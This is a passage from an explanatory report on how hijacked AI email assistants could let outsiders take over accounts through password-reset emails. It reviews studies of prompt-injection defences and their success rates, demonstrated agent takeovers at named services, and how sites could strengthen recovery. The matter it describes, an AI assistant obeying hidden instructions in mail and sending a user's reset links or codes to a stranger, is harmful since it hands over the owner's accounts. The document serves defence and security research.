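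These proposals give less protection to someone who wants her mail summarized. Reading the inbox matches her request, so a check on the assistant's actions would let it open the shop's reset email. The check could block the assistant only when it tried to send the link somewhere. Separate browsing does not help much either, because the assistant needs access to her mail to summarize it.

### How well injection defences hold

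If the assistant can read a reset link or code that still works and can send it out, the owner depends on it not to follow a stranger's instructions. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested this with 22,899 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to hijack a simulated mail assistant. Of these, 649 (2.83%) succeeded against an assistant running on gpt-5-mini with no added defence. In the original contest, an older model needed five defences together to get the success rate down to about 2%.

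The researchers then tested stronger designs against the 649 successful attacks. When they made the assistant put what it had read into a fixed data format, 92 attacks still succeeded. When they instead split the work between two agents to keep email contents away from the tool that sends mail, about two succeeded. Combining both measures stopped them all. This is a more practical version of the isolated reader, because the second agent can still act.

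However, people wrote those attacks for the contest's assistants, not for the new design. Tailored instructions worked far more often in the trials by Wu and colleagues. Also, the contest attacks tried to make the assistant send an email, so a low score does not rule out a leak through an image address.

Defences can also stop an assistant from doing its job. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a policy kept outside the agent's language model. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6%. The paper cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks raised success rates against defences inside the model from near zero to over 90%. But with Progent on, the agent completed 28.5% of simulated office tasks, down from 56.3%, and made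 about 15 times as many calls to language models.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off between security and task completion in tests with 40 newly generated attack cases. Without a defence, attacks on the older model GPT-4o mini succeeded in 45% of cases. CaMeL, a defence that stops untrusted text from changing the agent's plan, cut this to 5%, but the agent completed only 32.5% of its tasks. A defence that looks for injected text let 12.5% of attacks through and kept task completion at 75%. Each case accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between defences mean little.

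A low success rate per email offers little protection when an attacker can easily send many. If each of 20 emails had an independent 3% chance of hijacking the assistant, the chance that at least one worked would be about 46%.

### A choice for someone who wants summaries

The woman wants to know each morning what has arrived, and she doesn't need the assistant to reply to anyone. Complete isolation would take more technical work than she wants to do, and a day's delay would make the summary much less useful. A second mailbox for the assistant suits her better.

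A user leaves her accounts registered to her main address and disconnects the assistant from it. She opens a new mailbox and sets a rule in the main one that forwards messages from her family, colleagues and favourite newsletters. She connects the assistant only to the new mailbox, which she does not register as a recovery address anywhere. If the assistant is ChatGPT, it can send email only from the new address. She keeps its approval prompts on.

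When the outsider requests a reset for her shop account, the link stays in the main mailbox. His email with hidden instructions stays there too, because he is not on her list. If he hijacks the assistant by breaking into a friend's mailbox and writing from there, the assistant has no reset link to give him. It also has no access to her old mail, where it might have found her passport scan or backup codes.

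She has to choose carefully which senders to put on the forwarding list. If the shop sends offers and reset links from the same address, the rule would forward both, so she leaves the shop off the list. She spends a few minutes each day looking through the mail the rule didn't forward, which includes messages from people she doesn't know and any notice that one of her passwords has changed.

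## How websites can stop an inbox from being enough

The woman's second mailbox protects her only while she maintains its forwarding list. The shop could protect all its customers by requiring more than an emailed link to get into an account, or at least by making a takeover hard to hide.

Rao, Sonkeri and colleagues (2025), in *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, examined account recovery at 22 popular websites that offered two-factor authentication. They recovered their own accounts under different settings, from familiar and unfamiliar devices. Every site had at least one weakness. The slides describe 15 kinds of weakness but do not give the number of sites with each, so the audit shows what goes wrong better than it shows how often.

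### What weak recovery gives someone who reads the inbox

Some sites let a person sign in with the secret from a password-reset email without choosing a new password. This is the most useful flaw for an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed, because the owner's old password still works and she has no failed sign-in to make her suspicious. The reset email is still in her inbox, but she may think a stranger requested it by mistake.

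An intruder who has to set a new password may still go unnoticed if the site leaves the owner's existing sessions running. She stays signed in on her phone and laptop, and may not need the password for weeks. If she finds out and resets the password, the intruder stays signed in too.

For *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025) opened accounts at 111 leading websites between September 2024 and February 2025 and examined password resets at 109 of them. Only seven sites told the user that a reset would end all sessions, and four said it would end some. The researchers did not test whether sessions ended, so other sites may end them without saying so. After a reset, 51 sites automatically signed in whoever had reset the password.

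At 62 of the 109 sites, the researchers could choose the old password again. This can also hide a takeover, but only if the intruder already knows the password, and someone who can only read the inbox usually doesn't.

When a site doesn't require a second factor for recovery, the outsider and the owner can repeatedly take the account from each other, which Rao and colleagues call an arms race. Each reset cancels the other person's password, and this can continue until one of them changes the recovery address. If the outsider does that first, he no longer needs the owner's help, and she can no longer recover the account by email.

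Other sites ask for the second factor only after the reset. The outsider cannot get in, but he has cancelled the owner's password, so she has to reset it before she can sign in again. Wang and colleagues counted 12 sites where email access was enough to reset the password but not to open the account.

Some sites also skip the second factor on a device the account owner has used before. Rao and colleagues treat this as a danger from someone with physical access to her computer, such as an abusive partner. An AI agent working in her browser can also avoid the second factor this way, without physical access.

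The audit also found secrets that lasted too long. Some expired only after a week, and some stayed valid until someone used them. Others had a time limit but kept working after use, so a hijacked assistant could pass on a link the owner had already used.

### Asking for two proofs

Rao and colleagues recommend that sites always require two factors for recovery and check them together. The user would choose from all the factors she has registered, whether for signing in or for recovery.

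*Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* tested LinkedIn in early 2023. If an account had a second factor, LinkedIn asked for an emailed or texted code and then for the second factor. It also refused to let the same phone number be used for both, but its error message was misleading.

A second proof of identity is much stronger against an assistant that reads both email and texts if it never arrives as a message. Of the 33 two-factor sites that Wang and colleagues tested, 12 required two proofs to reset a password. According to their published patterns, an emailed code and a texted code were enough at seven of the 12, so the assistant would see everything needed for a reset at those sites. The other five required a code from an authenticator app.

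### What NIST says about email and texts

NIST forbids services that follow its guidelines from using email for out-of-band authentication, which means proving identity at sign-in through a separate channel. Its reasons are that a password alone may open the mailbox, someone may intercept the message in transit, and an attacker may reroute it by tampering with the system that directs internet traffic.

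The guidelines then exempt recovery codes because issuing them is not considered an authentication process. A service may therefore email a code to someone who says she cannot sign in, even though it may not email one as a second factor at sign-in. This distinction is hard to defend for accounts that need only one code for recovery, since all three reasons apply to that code too, but easier to defend at the second assurance level, where an emailed code is never enough by itself.

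NIST allows texted codes at sign-in but restricts them. Services must offer an alternative and should check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before texting a code. Those signs can reveal a SIM swap, but an assistant that reads texts on the owner's phone or computer produces none of them.

The rule that recovery at the second level may use two codes is stricter than it first appears. NIST recognises three ways of getting a code:

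- The user saves one when she opens the account.
- The service issues one to her registered address or number when she needs it.
- The service sends one to a trusted person she has named, who passes it on.

The user must get the two codes by different methods. Emailed and texted codes are both issued on request, so on a plain reading they do not meet this requirement together. But the user may instead combine one code with an authenticator tied to the account, and a registered phone number can count as an authenticator. Someone who can read both inboxes could therefore still satisfy the rule at a service that counts the user's phone number as an authenticator.

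An assistant with access to a user's inbox cannot read saved codes that are kept offline, for example on paper, as NIST intends. NIST requires saved codes to contain at least 64 random bits, and the service must replace a code after someone uses it.

An online shop does not have to follow any of these rules.

### Tying the secret to the browser that asked for it

Rao and colleagues also recommend binding each recovery secret to the session that requested it. One way to do this is with a cookie:

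1. Someone requests a reset, and the shop places a random value in that person's browser.
2. The shop stores the same value alongside the reset token and emails the link.
3. When someone opens the link, the shop accepts the token only if the browser also returns the matching value.

If a link works only with a value stored in the browser that requested it, a stolen link fails on another computer. This doesn't stop an attacker who requests the link himself, because his browser then holds the value. The browser token in van der Horst and Seamons's scheme has the same limitation.

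| Who requests the reset | Which browser submits the secret | Does binding stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | The outsider's | Yes |
| An agent in the owner's browser | The outsider's | Yes |
| The outsider | The outsider's | No |
| An agent in the owner's browser | The owner's | No |

The demonstrated takeovers cover three of these rows. Binding would have stopped the Perplexity and X takeovers as described, because they relied on an outside attacker using a code requested in the victim's browser. But an attacker who knows the victim's address could get around binding there by requesting the code themselves. Binding would have made no difference at Slack or Claude.ai, where the secret could be returned to the browser that requested it.

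Binding therefore protects against someone who steals a message the owner asked for, but only weakly against a planned attack. It also prevents a security scanner from using up a link by accident, because the scanner lacks the cookie. However, the link won't work for people who request a reset on a laptop and open the email on a phone. A site can avoid this problem by emailing a code instead, which they type into the page still open on the laptop.

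Shorter lifetimes offer similarly limited protection. Rao and colleagues advise sites to keep lifetimes short and never extend them, but do not recommend a specific length. A short lifetime helps against an assistant that runs once a day, but in the earlier timeline the outsider used the link six minutes after requesting it, so a ten-minute lifetime would not have stopped him. A five-minute lifetime would have, but some honest users' emails would arrive too late for them to use the link.

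### Ending sessions and warning the owner somewhere else

According to Rao and colleagues, when someone successfully recovers an account, the site should end every other session and forget any trusted devices. It should not end sessions when someone only requests a recovery, because then anyone who knew the owner's address could sign her out. Ending sessions does not keep an attacker out, but it alerts the owner that something has happened and removes the attacker when she recovers the account.

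Alerts can serve the same purpose, but the audit found that sites do not send one for every security change and favour email when they do. Of the 109 sites where Krause and colleagues examined password resets, 45 sent no notice that the password had changed. An alert sent only to the inbox the outsider is using reaches a hijacked assistant before it reaches the account owner.

Rao and colleagues would have a site warn the user when someone requests account recovery and again when recovery succeeds. The first warning would go to the recovery address and any session already open. The second would go through every channel the site has, including notifications from its own app. An app notification would reach the woman's phone even if an outsider could see all her email. A warning inside the website is less dependable, since an agent that controls her browser might close it.

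An alert is most useful if the account's owner can still stop the takeover. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* reports that Google had one recovery route that allowed this at the time of its tests. A user who could not reach her Google mailbox entered a code sent to her phone and registered a new email address. Google waited 48 hours before sending a reset message to that address, and notified the account's owner in the meantime so that she could cancel the reset.

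### Extra checks for unusual requests

That route was open only to someone using a browser that had signed in to the account before. Google was using what the paper calls risk-based account recovery, which means checking for risk during recovery as many large sites do at sign-in. If the browser and internet address match the owner's past sign-ins, recovery proceeds as normal. If they differ somewhat, the site asks for more proof, and if they look like an attack, it may refuse.

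*Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* reports two experiments. The first, from October 2021 to March 2022, used four Google accounts and varied the browser and the internet address. For the second, the researchers signed in to new accounts at Amazon, Dropbox, GOG and LinkedIn more than 20 times over about six weeks to establish a normal pattern. They then tried to recover the accounts in January 2023, once from the usual browser and once through Tor, a browser that hides its user's location.

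| Service | What changed when the request looked unusual |
|---|---|
| Google | Questions about an old password, stricter phone prompts, or fewer ways to recover |
| LinkedIn | A CAPTCHA, with one to five rounds |
| Amazon | A CAPTCHA, but only for one of the accounts |
| Dropbox | Nothing |
| GOG | Nothing |

In the paper's examples of password-only accounts that accepted an emailed code, none of the extra checks would have kept out someone who could read that code. A CAPTCHA does not stop a person, and Google's question about an old password was not much stronger, since the researchers could skip it. Google was much stricter when an account used texted codes as a second factor. A user on an unfamiliar browser then needed access to both the phone and the account's mailbox.

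Like checks at sign-in, recovery checks probably protect even less when the request comes from the victim's own browser. When Google sent a prompt to the account owner's phone, she only had to press a button confirming that it was her if the browser was familiar. If the browser and address were unfamiliar, she also had to pick the number that matched the one on the recovery page. An agent in her browser would trigger the easier prompt, which she might approve without thinking.

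The researchers did not test an AI agent, and the services may have changed since 2023. A site could also look for signs of automation, such as how quickly a visitor moves between pages, though Claude.ai's bot check did not stop Zenity's program. Requiring proof from outside the browser is a stronger barrier because it does not depend on the site detecting unusual behavior.

### Passkeys with email behind them

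If the woman registers a passkey at the shop but the shop keeps its "forgot your password?" link, the outsider can still request a reset and take over her account through her inbox, as before. The passkey does protect her from fake versions of the shop's website, which cannot use it.

Most sites that offer passkeys still accept passwords and existing second factors, according to *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026). An automated search of the 100,000 most popular websites found passkey support at 9,397, about 12% of those it could reach. Much of that support came through buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The search covered login pages and did not test account recovery.

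Wang and colleagues tested account recovery. With two-factor authentication off, 15 of their 49 sites accepted a passkey as the only proof of identity. Their simplified patterns show that access to the email inbox alone was enough to get into an account at all 15. With two-factor authentication on, email access alone was enough at one of the 14 sites that supported passkeys, text message access alone was enough at three, and the two together were enough at 12. One way to prevent this would be to use a passkey to approve password resets, but none of the sites did so.

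A site could instead stop accepting email as a way into the account, but then a user who loses her passkey may be locked out. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) concludes that passkeys confined to one device offer no easy recovery from loss. Synced passkeys reduce the risk because the user can get them back on another device. The size of the reduction depends on how many of her devices hold the passkey, and she may also forget the master password that protects her synced passkeys.

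Syncing also makes the security of passkeys depend partly on the company that stores them. If someone can recover the woman's account there using messages her assistant reads, they may also be able to get her passkeys, depending on what else the company requires before it releases passkeys to a new device.

### Honest users who cannot get back in

Sites have a good reason to keep recovery easy. Most people who ask for a reset really have forgotten their password, and a stricter procedure will lock some of them out. Rao and colleagues cite a figure that four in five users had forgotten at least one credential in the previous 90 days.

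Suppose 200,000 of a shop's customers reset their passwords in a year. A stricter reset rule that wrongly turns away 1% of them would lock out 2,000 honest people. The threat from AI assistants alone would justify this only if the rule prevented a great many takeovers of a kind that no real victim has yet reported. The case for the rule is stronger once the shop counts intruders who get into mailboxes with stolen passwords, since the rule stops them too.

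Büttner and Gruschka measured the risk that people will be locked out of their accounts. They asked the Google and Apple users in their survey which devices held each of their credentials, then worked out the smallest number of things each user could lose before losing the account. Ten of the 94 Google users and 17 of the 91 Apple users would be locked out if they lost a single thing, which was the main phone in all ten Google cases and 16 of the Apple ones. These figures don't show how many people actually lose their accounts.

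In tests of recovery procedures, Amft and colleagues failed to regain 34 of their 71 accounts, though they withheld identity documents that a real owner might have sent. Google refused some attempts from unfamiliar browsers even though the researchers owned the accounts, and a recovery route that worked one day could fail on another. A traveller whose phone and laptop have been stolen would also be using an unfamiliar browser.

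The best recovery rule would keep out someone who can read the woman's messages but still let her in after she loses her phone. The table compares some possible rules, assuming she can read her email on a laptop and has no backup of her authenticator app.

| What the site requires | Someone who reads her email | Someone who reads her email and texts | The owner without her phone |
|---|---|---|---|
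| Emailed link | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in |
| Emailed link and texted code | Stopped | Gets in | Waits for a new SIM card |
| Emailed link and authenticator code | Stopped | Stopped | Locked out |
| Emailed link and printed code | Stopped | Stopped | Gets in if she kept the code |
| Emailed link, then a 48-hour wait with alerts elsewhere | Gets in unless she objects | Gets in unless she objects | Gets in after two days |

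Printed backup codes work best, but few people have them. Only eight of the 94 Google users in Büttner and Gruschka's survey had set them up. Rao and colleagues recommend that sites ask for two verified methods of different types when a user opens an account, and NIST likewise tells services to encourage at least two separate ways of signing in. This makes stricter recovery less likely to lock people out, but it also makes sign-up longer, and a shop may fear losing customers as a result.

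A shop could also relax the rule for the parts of an account that matter less. It could let the woman log in with an emailed link and then browse and fill a basket, but hide her saved address and order history, and refuse to charge her card or change her recovery address until she gives a second proof or 48 hours pass. Someone reading her inbox could still log in, but would get little of value before she had a chance to object.
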